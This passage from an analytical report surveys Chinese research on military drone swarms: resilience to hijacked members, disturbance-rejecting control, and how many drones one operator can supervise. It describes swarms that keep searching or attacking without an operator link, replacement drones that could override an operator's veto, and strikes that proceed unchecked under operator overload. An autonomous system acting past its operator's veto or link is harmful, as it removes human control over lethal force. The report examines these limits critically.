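A swarm's links also change as it flies, and no fast method is known for checking the robustness of an arbitrary network. One answer is to choose a formation that guarantees enough links. Zhang (章), Wu (伍) and colleagues (2025) arrange drones in a lattice so that the network can tolerate a set number of attacks, and they extend the lattice toward a new area without losing that tolerance. They tested the idea in two simulations. The method's drawback is that the formation has to suit the network as well as the mission. Co-author Wu Yiming very probably also wrote the 2016 dissertation on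 agreement under attack that Shi and colleagues cite for their section on architecture. Another co-author's second affiliation, the East China Institute of Computing Technology, belongs to the state electronics group CETC, which gives the paper a defense link.

Even a well-connected swarm can fail if honest drones imitate one another. *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (2026) argues that most defenses assume each honest drone has a fixed error rate and errs independently of the others. Suppose five drones vote on whether a truck is a radar. If one hacked drone votes yes and two honest drones with blurry pictures copy it, the group votes three to two for a strike.

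### A few trusted drones

*Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Containment Control of Multi-UAV Networks in Adversarial Environments* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that relies on a few "trusted" drones instead of a guess at how many drones are bad. Designers protect the trusted drones with identity checks, hardened hardware or cryptography, and every other drone can identify which of its neighbors are trusted. The researchers are from Beihang University, a Beijing system-design institute and a CETC research institute.

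In each round, a drone calculates the smallest shape with no dents that contains its own position and those of its trusted neighbors. It ignores any neighbor that reports a position outside the shape and moves toward a weighted average of the remaining positions. In the altitude example, a drone at 98 meters with one trusted neighbor at 101 would accept only reports between 98 and 101 meters. It would discard both the false report of 200 and an honest neighbor's report of 102.

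The method uses shapes because positions have more than one coordinate. If three honest drones form a triangle, trimming north-south and east-west values separately only keeps the result inside a rectangle around the triangle. The group could end up in a corner of the rectangle that no combination of honest positions would produce.

The required links are also easier to check than robustness. The trusted drones must be linked so that at least one can reach all the others, and every ordinary drone must receive reports from at least one trusted drone. For two-dimensional movement, the recommended minimum is two trusted drones, because an ordinary drone connected to only one may discard too many honest reports.

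In simulations with 200 drones, nine of them trusted, the healthy drones still came together when 50 others oscillated or 100 others flew away. In a simulation with 36 drones, 16 of them hostile and four trusted, the new method succeeded where two older ones failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which treat all drones alike and so did not benefit from the four trusted ones.

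Zhang, Liu and colleagues report no flights by real drones. The closest they came was a hardware-in-the-loop test, which connected flight-control modules to a flight simulator. Five simulated drones flew in formation until one veered north under attack. Two healthy drones drifted after it when the system used ordinary averaging, but they held their places with the new method.

The plan depends on the assumption that attacks and faults never affect its few trusted drones. If the broken altimeter belonged to the trusted drone, the drone at 98 meters would accept every report up to 200, and the original problem would return. An enemy would therefore have good reason to capture a trusted drone.

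One variation gives people some influence over the group by adding "leaders", which an operator may steer remotely. The healthy drones then gather inside the area that the leaders mark out. In the simulation, three stationary leaders kept the healthy drones inside a triangle despite the presence of 100 hostile drones that could move freely.

### Voting members out

Trimming discards bad reports but leaves the bad member in the group. Sang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove that member in *Design of Consensus Algorithm for UAV Swarm Identity Authentication*. They work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, and intend their work for swarms used in strikes, reconnaissance and fire support.

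A ground station gives each drone a secret key and a digital certificate, and stores the certificates on a blockchain. When drones communicate, they check each other's credentials. They vote on what to add to the shared record using a version of PBFT, a 1999 method that tolerates f dishonest members if the group has at least 3f + 1. Four drones can tolerate one dishonest member, and seven can tolerate two. In a group of four, a decision needs three matching votes, and any two sets of three voters have at least two drones in common. At least one of those two is honest and won't vote for contradictory decisions, so the dishonest drone can't get both approved.

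Ordinary PBFT requires nearly every drone to message every other, which takes 19,800 messages per decision for 100 drones. Sang and colleagues divide the swarm into groups with leaders and combine many signatures into one, which cuts the number to 495. In their simulations, the swarm handled 250 percent more transactions on average, with 70 percent less delay.

Each drone also has a reputation score, which rises when it takes part in votes properly and falls when it doesn't. High scorers become leaders, and the swarm expels any drone whose score drops too low. In simulated swarms of 30 to 60 drones with between 3 and 14 malicious ones, the system removed all the malicious drones within six rounds.

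These malicious drones were fairly easy to catch because they misbehaved openly, for instance by sending invalid signatures or delaying important messages. An enemy could instead have a captured drone behave well until it became a leader. At a leader's first offense, the system would reset its score to the level of a newcomer rather than expel it. A certificate also doesn't prove that a report is true, so the drone with the broken altimeter would pass every identity check.

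According to the paper, the whole swarm can tolerate almost a third of its drones being malicious. This figure comes from adding up the limits for the separate groups, so it holds only if the malicious drones are spread out. In a group of one leader and nine followers, four malicious drones exceed the limit even if the other 90 drones in the swarm are honest. Assigning followers at random makes such a cluster less likely. Two limitations acknowledged in the paper are that the system becomes slow when malicious drones attack together and that it currently works only for swarms of identical drones.

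Sang and colleagues ran the swarm as a Python program and simulated the small onboard computers too. No drones flew in their tests either.

The swarm laboratory's call didn't specify who expels a bad robot. Under this scheme, the swarm can do it through the scores, or the ground station can do it by canceling the robot's certificate, after which the other drones refuse contact with it. But expelling an armed drone doesn't disarm it or bring it down, so these methods protect the swarm from a bad member much better than they protect people below.

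Neither this paper nor the one on trusted drones names its funder. Both grant numbers contain the letters JCJQ, which probably stand for 基础加强 (*jichu jiaqiang*, "basic strengthening"), so the same program may well have funded both. A military funder seems likely given the authors and the subject, but under the strict test both papers count only as defense-linked.

### What became of the proposals

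These papers cover much of what Shi and colleagues wanted for communication and architecture. Sang's team built identity checks, encryption, a blockchain and clusters with replaceable leaders. The other teams worked on keeping a group together when members fail or turn hostile. So far, all of this work has only reached simulation or bench testing.

The plan deserves little credit for these results, since neither Sang's paper nor the one on trusted drones cites it, and most of the ideas are older. The plan refers to a 2018 Chinese method for secure clusters of drones and a 2020 blockchain design for swarms in combat. Shi and colleagues seem to have described where the field was going more than they shaped it. The field has grown since, and by 2025 there was enough work for Dai (代, 2025) to publish a review, funded by civilian grants, that covers swarm security under five headings: individual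 vehicles, networks, identity, communication and data.

Shi and colleagues called the direction of a swarm's learning a new challenge, but none of those headings covers it. The later papers don't deal with it either, because their drones follow fixed rules and don't learn. Engineers have made more progress on defending a swarm against hostile members than on guiding what it learns, perhaps because a false report is much easier to define mathematically than a wrong direction of learning.

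These papers also show no sign of the national verification platform. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the flight simulator X-Plane for their hardware test, and Sang's team wrote its own program. Each team chose the attackers its method had to defeat, whereas a shared platform could have let somebody else choose them.

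## Keeping a vehicle under control when conditions change

In a swarm, readings from healthy drones can outweigh those from a drone with a broken altimeter. A drone flying alone has to rely on its own software to determine whether the wind has changed, a motor has worn out or a sensor is wrong, and to respond before it crashes. Guo Lei, a control engineer at Beihang University, has worked on such problems since 2002. *Dynamic closed-loop uncertainty quantification theory with intelligent unmanned systems applications* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the results into one framework for unmanned vehicles.

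The work has defense ties. Beihang is one of the Seven Sons, and co-author Bao Weimin belongs to the science and technology commission of CASC, China's main state space contractor. The listed grants all come from the civilian National Natural Science Foundation, but the paper calls testing a key step toward unmanned warfare and argues that current test methods can't meet the needs of equipment that will face an enemy.

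The central term, 干扰 (*ganrao*), is another word with two meanings. Here it mostly means "disturbance", which covers gusts, friction, sensor noise and anything else that makes a vehicle behave differently from its model. It is also the ordinary word for jamming. *Refined Anti-disturbance Control* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, uses it in both senses, so a title about "anti-干扰 control" could refer to the weather or to electronic warfare.

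### Why calculations made beforehand fail

Engineers often study uncertainty before a vehicle leaves the ground. For example, they simulate it at many possible wind speeds and see how widely the results vary. This method works well for a bridge because the bridge has almost no effect on the wind it will meet.

A drone's actions change the disturbances it faces. When a gust pushes it west, it tilts east, and the tilt changes how the wind acts on its frame. Sensor errors also affect its motion. If a faulty reading shows a drift that never happened, the drone moves to correct it, and the next reading includes that movement. Guo and colleagues point out that errors pass from decision to action and from sensing back to decision at the same time, so engineers can't calculate the two effects separately and add them up. To predict the disturbances, engineers would need to know the drone's actions,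 which depend on the disturbances.

The paper's main example is a robot arm pressing on a surface. The force on the arm depends on how stiff the surface is and how far the arm has moved. That force moves the arm, which changes the force, so a table of likely forces drawn up in advance would soon be wrong.

Advance calculation is still useful, for example in choosing motors that are strong enough. The group's own methods also learn some things before flight, but they add software that keeps estimating the disturbances during flight.

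### Describing and estimating disturbances

The framework from Guo and colleagues first sorts disturbances by source, mathematical type and point of entry. Some follow a pattern engineers can model, some have only a known maximum, and some are random. Sensor noise adds to a measurement, while a failing motor reduces the effect of every command it receives. Engineers often combine all unknowns into one error term instead, but they then have to guard against the worst case for all of them, which makes the vehicle sluggish or imprecise.

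The second step is to estimate the disturbances separately. The basic estimator deals with one disturbance in one direction. Let x be the drone's speed, u the acceleration that its rotors provide, and d an unknown acceleration caused by the wind. The rate at which the speed changes, written x', is then

x' = u + d

The software keeps an estimate of the wind, d̂, and updates it according to

d̂' = L(d − d̂)

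The number L, called the gain, sets how quickly the estimate catches up with d. The software can't apply the update rule directly, because the rule contains d, the quantity being estimated. Instead, it calculates d̂ = z + Lx, where z is a stored number that changes at the rate z' = −L(d̂ + u). Everything in those two expressions is known or measured, and combining them with the equation for x' gives back the update rule.

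Suppose the wind accelerates the drone sideways at a constant 2 meters per second squared, L is 5 per second and the estimate starts at 0. The error in the estimate at time t is 2e^(−5t), which falls to 0.74 after 0.2 seconds, 0.27 after 0.4 and about 0.1 after 0.6. If the rotors continuously cancel the estimated wind, the drone picks up a sideways speed of about 0.4 meters per second, which ordinary steering can then remove. Without any correction, it would reach 1.2 meters per second after 0.6 seconds and keep accelerating.

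The estimate always lags behind a wind that keeps strengthening. If d grows at a steady rate r, the error settles at r/L, so a larger L reduces the error.

### Why the gain can't be as large as possible

With L at 20, the error in the example would fall to 0.1 in 0.15 seconds. But the software multiplies the measured speed by L, so it also multiplies any mistake in the measurement. If the reading jumps by 0.1 meters per second when the actual speed hasn't changed, the wind estimate jumps by 0.5 when L is 5 and by 2 when L is 20, which makes the rotors react to a false wind as strong as the real one.

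*Design and Control of an Actively Morphing Quadrotor with Vertically Foldable Arms* (2025) describes this kind of estimator as a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones. A small L removes more noise but also smooths away real gusts. Designers can also add filters. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) uses one to discard isolated wild readings and two more to smooth the rest.

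Filtering doesn't correct a sensor that is always wrong by the same amount. If the speed reading becomes permanently 0.1 meters per second too high, the wind estimate jumps once and then returns to the correct value. The drone flies that much too slowly from then on. The wind estimate no longer shows the fault, so detecting it takes a second source of information, such as satellite positioning.

Guo and colleagues therefore want designers to check first whether they can distinguish the disturbances with the available sensors. If so, the group combines a disturbance estimator with a statistical filter for random noise. It has used this approach to locate drones by radio and to align inertial navigation systems, which track a vehicle's movement without outside signals.

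### Pushing back, using the wind or giving way

When the software can estimate a disturbance, it compensates by commanding an equal push in the opposite direction. It uses ordinary feedback to reduce the effects of other disturbances without identifying their causes.

A third option is to use the disturbance. Air drag opposes a drone's motion, so it helps to damp unwanted swings. A conventional controller may use power to cancel this drag and then use more power to create damping. The Beihang controller does not cancel the drag where it helps.

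Xie and colleagues explain why trying to cancel every disturbance is a bad idea. Countering strong wind drains the battery, rapid corrections wear out motors, and compensation can feed sensor noise into the controls or make flexible parts vibrate. The motors may also reach their limit. Spacecraft turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy wheels, and a wheel countering the pressure of sunlight may get stuck at its maximum torque. Pointing errors then build up, and the craft may even suffer 失控 (loss of control), which here means only that it can't turn hard enough.

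When a vehicle can no longer carry out its task, the framework's next step is to replan. Suppose a drone weighs 20 newtons and each of its four rotors can lift 10. In steady flight, all four have to push equally, or the drone would start to turn or tip. If wear limits one rotor to 7 newtons, the others have to match it, and the usable total falls from 40 to 28. This cuts the sideways push the drone can resist while holding its altitude from about 35 newtons to about 20. If a storm pushes with 25 newtons, the drone can't hold its position, however accurate its estimator is. The planner has to choose an easier task, such as drifting with the wind or landing.

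The group's software calculates which maneuvers a damaged drone can still fly safely and adjusts its route and speed to fit. For spacecraft, it also predicts how long a worn part will last and allows poorer performance to extend the part's life. The main controller stays in charge but receives less demanding commands, whereas a backup controller would take over when the main one was about to break a safety limit.

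A vehicle that replans departs from its original instructions. That is sensible for a drone with a weak rotor, since following them could destroy it. But an officer may have had a reason for ordering the drone to hold its position, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss whether a person should approve the change.

### Testing and learning in flight

The last step is for the vehicle to test itself while it operates. A drone that keeps leaning left may have a weak left rotor, or its load may have slid to the left. The two look much the same in a steady hover. If the software briefly changes the thrust, the effect of the weak rotor changes too, while the weight of the load stays constant. Xie and colleagues report that such test signals reduced false alarms and missed faults on a drone, but they give no figures.

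The vehicle can also improve its estimates. One of the group's methods splits a disturbance into a part that stays the same, which the software learns before flight, and a part that varies, which it estimates during flight. A successor review with contributors from Beihang and CASC, *Intelligent systems engineering theory for complex dynamical systems with composite disturbances/uncertainties* (2026), is more ambitious, calling for "learning while operating" and "lifelong learning".

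Adjusting a few numbers that describe wind or a load is very different from the unpredictable learning in China's 2022 criteria for "unacceptable" weapons, because the goal and most of the controller stay fixed. Guo and colleagues want vehicles whose algorithms, hardware and behavior evolve together, including in contests with an opponent. This broader aim is harder to judge because they describe no limit on what may change.

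### From the laboratory to the air

The 2025 paper presents three applications, with very few numbers.

- **A robot arm** estimated the force of its contact with a surface without a force sensor. In experiments it was more accurate than two standard estimators, by an unstated margin.
- **A spacecraft steering device** called a control moment gyroscope turns the craft by tilting a spinning wheel. The group modeled 12 disturbances affecting it and designed estimators to separate and cancel them. The paper gives no performance results.
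- **A drone** that made use of air drag followed its path more accurately in flight experiments than with four standard controllers. Other experiments tested responses to hostile attacks and reported large but unquantified improvements.

Xie and colleagues later supplied some of the missing figures. The drag method improved the drone's tracking accuracy by 16.9 percent without using extra energy. In a separate satellite application, using a disturbance improved final pointing accuracy by 91.64 percent and cut energy use by 71.69 percent. The satellite figures are hard to interpret because the review doesn't describe the test or the controller used for comparison.

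The group's 2026 flight tests are easier to assess. Both involve drones with jointed arms, which are difficult to control because every movement of the arm pushes on the drone. *CAPTURER* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that finds objects with its own cameras and picks them up indoors and outdoors. It grabbed a marker pen 1.5 centimeters thick while flying at more than 1.5 meters per second. *A Learning-Enhanced Control Scheme for Aerial Manipulator Under Composite Disturbances* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone controlled by software that had learned in simulation how the arm affects the drone. An estimator like the one above handled the wind and the learned model's errors.

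Both teams flew a drone around a clover-shaped course while a fan blew at up to 8 meters per second. The table compares each new controller with a version that didn't compensate for disturbances.

| Test in fan wind | Mean error without compensation | Mean error with it | Largest error without compensation | Largest error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURER, October 2026 | 5.26 cm | 2.84 cm | 13.07 cm | 7.31 cm |
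| Learning-enhanced control, November 2026 | 6.43 cm | 3.47 cm | 13.95 cm | 11.09 cm |

Compensation cut the mean error by 46 percent in both tests, but in the November test it cut the largest error by only about a fifth. The largest error matters more when a drone is flying close to a wall.

The comparisons with rival controllers are less dependable. Both papers report a rival with a mean error of 4.56 centimeters in the wind, a largest error of 11.48 and a standard deviation of 2.24, but the October paper's rival uses a disturbance estimator and the November paper's uses a neural network. The papers also report another three identical figures for their own controllers, although the controllers and flight speeds differ. At least one of the tables probably contains mistakes, so the exact margins need checking.

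The fan tests are also fairly gentle. The November team chose a fan because it provides a repeatable disturbance, and didn't try to reproduce outdoor wind. Its drone got its position from a motion-capture system in the room, which is far more reliable than satellite signals under jamming. The tests didn't include a failing rotor. The team's proposed uses, such as work at disaster and construction sites, are civilian.

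### Failures that look like success

These methods can prevent many accidents caused by wind, shifting loads, worn motors and brief sensor errors. They work if the problem shows up in the vehicle's measurements and the vehicle has enough power left to respond.

Those measurements don't reveal a wrong target, because the estimator compares predicted motion with measured motion, and the two match when a drone flies smoothly toward the wrong truck. Better control would make the drone more likely to hit that truck. Guo and colleagues consider an enemy who tampers with a drone, and their software limits the drone to routes it can safely fly. But a false route may also be safe to fly, so detecting the tampering requires another method.

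A badly set goal can lead the framework to treat a dangerous disturbance as useful. Xie and colleagues count a disturbance as useful if it lowers a mission's total "cost", which designers define in advance. If that cost includes only time and energy, a tailwind could count as useful even if it carried the drone over a crowded market.

The software can also mistake a person's pull for wind. If someone grabs a hovering drone to stop it, an estimator that models only wind will make the drone push back harder. A radio command to land changes the drone's instructions, so the estimator doesn't resist it. Designers who want people to be able to stop a machine by hand have to make the software distinguish a person's pull from a gust.

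## One operator supervising many drones

Since 2024, Chinese arms makers and state television have presented several systems in which one person directs dozens or hundreds of drones through a screen and a radio link. These systems make it harder to follow the rule that a human commander decides, because each additional drone leaves that person less time to consider any one decision.

### The Atlas strike

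The best documented system is Atlas (阿特拉斯), which the state broadcaster CCTV showed hitting a target in March 2026. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes a shot list and a script. The launch vehicle, Swarm-2, carries the logo of CETC, the state electronics group, and first appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. CCTV doesn't say who funded Atlas, so this report classes it as defense-linked.

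Engineers set up three similar-looking targets on a test range, and the swarm had to destroy the one representing a command vehicle. An engineer, Zhang Wei, announced that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and would carry out "an autonomous strike". A drone's camera then showed the target getting closer, and the drone hit it.

CCTV says one operator can control up to 96 drones, but it doesn't say how many flew that day. A Swarm-2 vehicle holds 48, so 96 would need two vehicles, but the script describes only one. The shot list includes an animation of the swarm. In the strike, one drone hits one target, which is weak evidence of good target recognition. A drone choosing at random would pick the right target a third of the time, and CCTV doesn't say how many attempts the team made.

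The footage shows an operator at work, but CCTV doesn't explain what the operator approved. People evidently chose the strike zone and the type of target in advance. CCTV's script puts the identification before the launch, which would have given an officer a chance to check the target first. In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English transcript of a longer program, the launcher opens first and Zhang announces the identification afterward. The order may just reflect how an editor cut the film, but if the identification did come after the launch, no one could have approved this particular target before takeoff.

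The longer program also describes reserve drones that immediately replace any drone the swarm loses. This is useful in battle, but it could undermine an operator's veto. If an operator recalls a drone because its target looks like an ambulance, the software might count that drone as lost and send another to the same target. To prevent this, designers would have to make a veto apply to the target as well as the drone.

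### When the link fails

The Atlas footage doesn't show what happens when the operator loses contact, and accounts differ on what its engineers said about this. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes CETC engineers on state television as saying that "even with zero signal" the drones know how to finish the mission together and that they operate "without human controls". In the FindTube transcript, apparently of the same program, both are goals, and engineers want drones to understand their teammates' intentions without communication and "ultimately" to work together without human control across air, land and water.

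CETC's own assessment fits the transcript better. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, summarizes a September article by the group's intelligent technology institute, which says that swarms of identical drones can already recover by themselves from lost communications and interference, but that mixed swarms still struggle under heavy jamming. The first claim leaves out what a swarm does when it recovers. It could fly home, continue searching or continue attacking, and these would leave the operator with very different amounts of control.

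Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), has been slightly more specific about another swarm. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), Xiang told CCTV that the team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference. Drones that use the algorithm can plan their own routes and keep searching an area together. Xiang mentioned searching but not attacking, and didn't specify whether the interference blocked satellite navigation, the links between drones or the link to the operator.

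The engineering motive is that cutting the radio link has been the cheap and reliable way to stop drones, as the trade site DroneXL (2026) noted in June in an article about a Chinese paper on swarms that hunt through jamming. The site's writer doubted that the software would perform as well in a real battle, with broken sensors, but took the intent seriously.

### One soldier and 200 drones

Xiang's swarm is also the subject of the largest claim about a single operator. CCTV reported on January 20, 2026, that one soldier in the NUDT test could control more than 200 drones launched from several vehicles (Asia Society, 2026). Each drone could switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and striking.

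CCTV claimed that a single operator directed 200 drones, and DroneXL (2026) reported that the PLA had broadcast footage of this. Rediff, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, describes footage of more than one researcher watching the status of multiple drones on a screen, which doesn't confirm the claim.

| | Atlas | NUDT test |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | March 25, 2026 | January 20, 2026 |
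| Builder or tester | CETC | NUDT |
| CCTV's claim | One operator can control up to 96 drones | One person can control more than 200 |
| What the footage showed | An operator working, drones launching, one drone hitting a target | Researchers watching several drones on a screen |
| Number flown | Not stated | Perhaps more than 200, but the wording is ambiguous |
| What the operator approved | Not stated | Not stated |
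| Without a link | Not shown | A researcher says the drones keep searching under interference |

The newer part of the 2026 claims about flying 200 drones together is that a person stays in charge of them all. China had already set a record with that number by 2017, according to Ma's *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, which reports on a swarm contest that CETC was organizing. The contest's rules banned all human intervention from takeoff to landing. In one event, swarms had to find real targets among fake ones and lost points for hitting a fake.

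### The limit on attention

A simple formula shows how hard that is. Suppose a drone can fly safely for T seconds unattended and then needs a seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can attend to T/a others, so one person can manage

N = T/a + 1

drones. If T is 60 and a is 5, the operator can look after 12 other drones before the first needs attention again, which makes 13 in all.

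Turning the formula around gives the time that each drone must manage alone, T = (N − 1) × a. With 5 seconds of attention per drone, the results are:

| Drones per operator | Time each drone flies alone |
|---|---|
| 13 | 60 seconds |
| 48 | 235 seconds |
| 96 | 475 seconds, or about 8 minutes |
| 200 | 995 seconds, or almost 17 minutes |

At 100 kilometers per hour, a drone in the swarm of 200 would travel nearly 28 kilometers between one look and the next.

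The formula overstates how many drones one operator can supervise, because it assumes that the operator never rests and needs no time to recall what each drone was doing. If switching from one drone to the next takes another 2 seconds, the limit falls from 13 drones to 9. The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one after another, but a swarm that reaches a defended area may find many targets at once.

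The on-the-loop drone described earlier strikes after 40 seconds unless an officer cancels. An officer who takes 5 seconds to check each picture can check eight strikes in that time. If 96 drones announce strikes together, the other 88 go ahead without anyone having looked at them, even though the officer is formally on the loop for all 96.

The designers could make the drones hold fire until someone approves each strike, but the last drone would wait eight minutes for a decision, and a mobile target might be gone by then. A commander who kept losing targets this way would be tempted to change the setting.

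The Atlas demonstration didn't test this limit. Its swarm had one target, so the operator had at most one strike to approve, which is easy whether 10 drones are flying or 96. The operator's workload depends on how many decisions arrive at once. A harder trial would present 30 possible targets within a minute, several of them civilian trucks, and record how many the operator checked and how many mistakes the operator missed.

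### Supervising groups

Operators can manage more drones if they direct them in teams rather than individually. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020), a non-Chinese experiment, participants found three drones fairly manageable but had more trouble with more than six. Monitoring work grew in proportion to the number of drones, while the interactions among them grew much faster. Software that grouped the drones into teams helped because participants could stay on the loop, directing each team's behavior instead of steering every aircraft.

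DRONE's *オレゴン州立大学、ドローン100台を一人で群制御が可能に* (2024) reports that Oregon State University researchers showed one person could manage more than 100 autonomous drones without an excessive workload. This makes CETC's figure of 96 believable. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, described the work as additional data rather than the final answer on whether such systems are acceptable.

An operator with a tolerable workload may still be checking very little. Suppose 96 drones form eight teams of 12, and each team needs 5 seconds of attention. Each team then runs alone for 35 seconds at a time, compared with 475 seconds for each drone if the operator checked them one by one. But the operator now has less than half a second per drone. That is enough to notice that a team has strayed from its area, but not that one of its drones has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher.

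*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) distinguishes two jobs that the word "control" can cover. One of its studies examined how many aircraft a person can supervise, which means monitoring their health and status, and another examined how many a person can control, which includes managing the mission and the payload. CCTV's Chinese text on Atlas uses 操控 (*caokong*, "operate and control") and compares the operator to a person holding nearly 100 kites on one line. The comparison is apt because someone with a single line can pull in all the kites but can't easily bring down just one.

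One person supervising a large swarm can plausibly choose the search area, assign teams, watch for large errors and abort the whole mission, as long as the communications link holds. They can't review each strike if many come at once, so claims that a human is "on the loop" are believable only in this limited sense. A swarm-wide abort command might still satisfy China's 2022 proposal on "acceptable" weapons, even if the supervisor checks very little.

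### What Chinese experiments have measured

Experiments with operators could show how weak that supervision is, but published ones from PLA groups are hard to find. *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. All five authors work at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. They study how to design displays for the complex information that crewed aircraft and drones produce when they work together. This is a real problem for human control, but designing a readable display is only a small part of deciding how many drones an officer can command.

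The other Chinese studies come from civilian universities or from groups without a clear PLA connection. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that adding drones can overload the pilot who directs them. They overloaded people in a simulation and varied how blurred the background of the situation map was and how strongly its light and dark areas contrasted. Medium contrast worked best throughout. Low or medium blur helped most when the load was lighter, and medium or high blur helped most when it was heavier.

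This approach reduces operators' workload by showing them less of the background. That is reasonable if the background is irrelevant, but in a strike it might include a school next to the target. Tests should therefore measure both whether operators feel less overloaded and whether they still catch strikes that should be canceled.

In a related experiment, *Assessing optimal interaction for a cooperative operation interface of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared giving orders by keys, touch gestures, voice, and touch and voice together. Participants did jobs such as switching windows to see whether a drone had reached its area. Faster input lets an operator manage more drones because each one needs attention for less time. If each drone needed 4 seconds instead of 5, the operator in the first example could manage 16 drones instead of 13. But to manage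 200 drones that each fly alone for a minute, the operator would have to deal with each one in about 0.3 seconds.

Alerts are a more promising approach, since they direct the operator to the few drones that need help. In *Prototyping of UAV swarm control software*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about what software for large mixed swarms should do, drew up a simple prototype with an AI module, and had it checked against a list of usability principles. Overall satisfaction was 89 percent, but the evaluators found that warnings didn't stand out enough, which they rated a moderate problem. It could be serious for an operator with 96 drones. Satisfaction with a prototype also doesn't show whether a tired officer would notice its warnings during an attack.

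Alerts and automation can fail too. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University gave drone operators a standard set of simultaneous tasks, varied the frequency and severity of automation failures across four levels, and tracked the operators' eye movements. Failures reduced performance and trust and increased workload. A swarm operator would face the same effects when the drones most needed attention. If 10 of 96 drones malfunctioned and each needed 30 seconds of attention, the other 86 would get none for five minutes.

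Two other papers suggest what a fuller test of Atlas might include. *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator’s Mental Workload and Performance* (Huang, Alqatami and Zhang, 2024) compared how different mixes of air and ground vehicles affect people searching with them. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (University of Southampton, 2026) asked online participants to name the color of a drone that had vanished from a swarm, and to rate their workload after each round. One of its studies changed the swarm's size in small steps and another in large jumps. CETC could use a similar test to find out whether an Atlas operator notices when a reserve drone replaces a lost one.

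None of these Chinese studies is about adjusting a swarm's autonomy as its operator gets busier. A system could, for example, always let drones search freely but stop them from attacking when too many requests to the operator are unanswered. This limit would make the swarm slower in battle.

### From in the loop to on the loop

Some PLA writers accept that command is moving toward looser supervision. Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022), in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, a newsletter from the American research organization CNA, summarize a *PLA Daily* article on "human-on-the-loop" command. According to the article, having a human in the loop is an intermediate stage, and as the technology develops, militaries will be driven toward supervising autonomous weapons instead of approving each step.

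Other *PLA Daily* writers that year expected software to combine information automatically, take over supporting decisions to lighten the commander's load, and revise plans as the battle changed, according to the June 2022 issue of CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report*. They also expected weapons to analyze situations and respond to commands and sensor data by themselves. Together, these changes would leave the commander with mostly supervision. The limits of human attention support this forecast, at least for armies that insist on very few operators.

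By contrast, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy argued in *PLA Daily* that people would remain integral to unmanned operations, with a role in developing the technology, planning the operation and carrying it out. Kerrigan and colleagues summarize both articles in the same issue but don't indicate that one was a reply to the other.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Engineers decide before a war what the software may attack, and planners decide before a mission where it may look. Both can spend hours on decisions that an operator would have to make in seconds. People remain essential to an on-the-loop system because it depends heavily on this earlier work. The main disagreement would be over the third stage, where a supervisor with 200 drones can do much less than the naval researcher's argument seems to require.

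Political doctrine doesn't settle how many drones one person should supervise. An officer of the People's Armed Police, also writing in *PLA Daily* in 2022, quoted Xi's statement that humans are the "decisive factor" in war and always will be, and concluded that troops need good morale, technical skill and political education. An army could follow that advice and still assign one soldier to supervise 200 drones.

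The PLA could also assign more soldiers. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that *PLA Daily* writers now consider drone war too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, Ukraine's software for sharing a picture of the battlefield with frontline units. If ten officers shared 200 drones and each could decide without asking a superior, a drone would have to fly unsupervised for 95 seconds instead of 995. American analysts quoted by the site doubt that the Party will let officers decide on their own. Adding operators would also sacrifice one of the main attractions of swarms, which Hosford describes as deploying more drones without more people or training.

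### Beyond concepts

Wang and colleagues at RAND found that PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 discussed multi-agent cooperation, in which several machines or programs divide up a task, but gave no concrete applications. The 2026 broadcasts, however, show NUDT testing drones that divide scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles among themselves, and CETC demonstrating a sequence from reconnaissance to a hit.

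RAND's finding may still be right for its period, but this shows that a search of publications can reveal little about hardware. CETC exhibited the Swarm-2 vehicle in November 2024, in the middle of the period, and China's 200-drone record was at least seven years old by then. A 2022 Chinese review, *Technology application and development trend of intelligent unmanned system*, already described unmanned combat as moving from concept to use, but listed swarm coordination and natural human-machine interaction among the technologies it still needed.

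The newer evidence also has limits. It comes from test ranges and state television, and a PLA unit that uses many drones isn't necessarily using a swarm. Asia Society describes January footage in which a navy unit's mock enemy sends waves of attack drones at ships, but those drones could have been ordinary aircraft on preset routes. CETC itself describes only swarms of identical drones as mature. Its institute lists coordination among air, ground and sea vehicles as a gap and says tactical innovation against an opponent is still exploratory.

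The institute also criticizes its own industry for duplicated projects and hype. It says that an impressive formation isn't necessarily useful in combat, and asks for more realistic drills. It proposes judging swarms by their survivability, situational awareness, planning, mission execution, and ability to learn, none of which measures whether the operator understands what the swarm is doing.

One Chinese team has worked on that last problem, though for patrols, rescue and deliveries. Zhang's *Chinese team creates drones with ‘human brains’ able to tackle complex tasks* describes drones that divide up their work in a "group chat" in human language, which makes their behavior easier for operators to understand. An operator could probably follow the chat among a handful of drones, but wouldn't have time to read it with 96.

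## Explaining machine decisions to pilots and commanders

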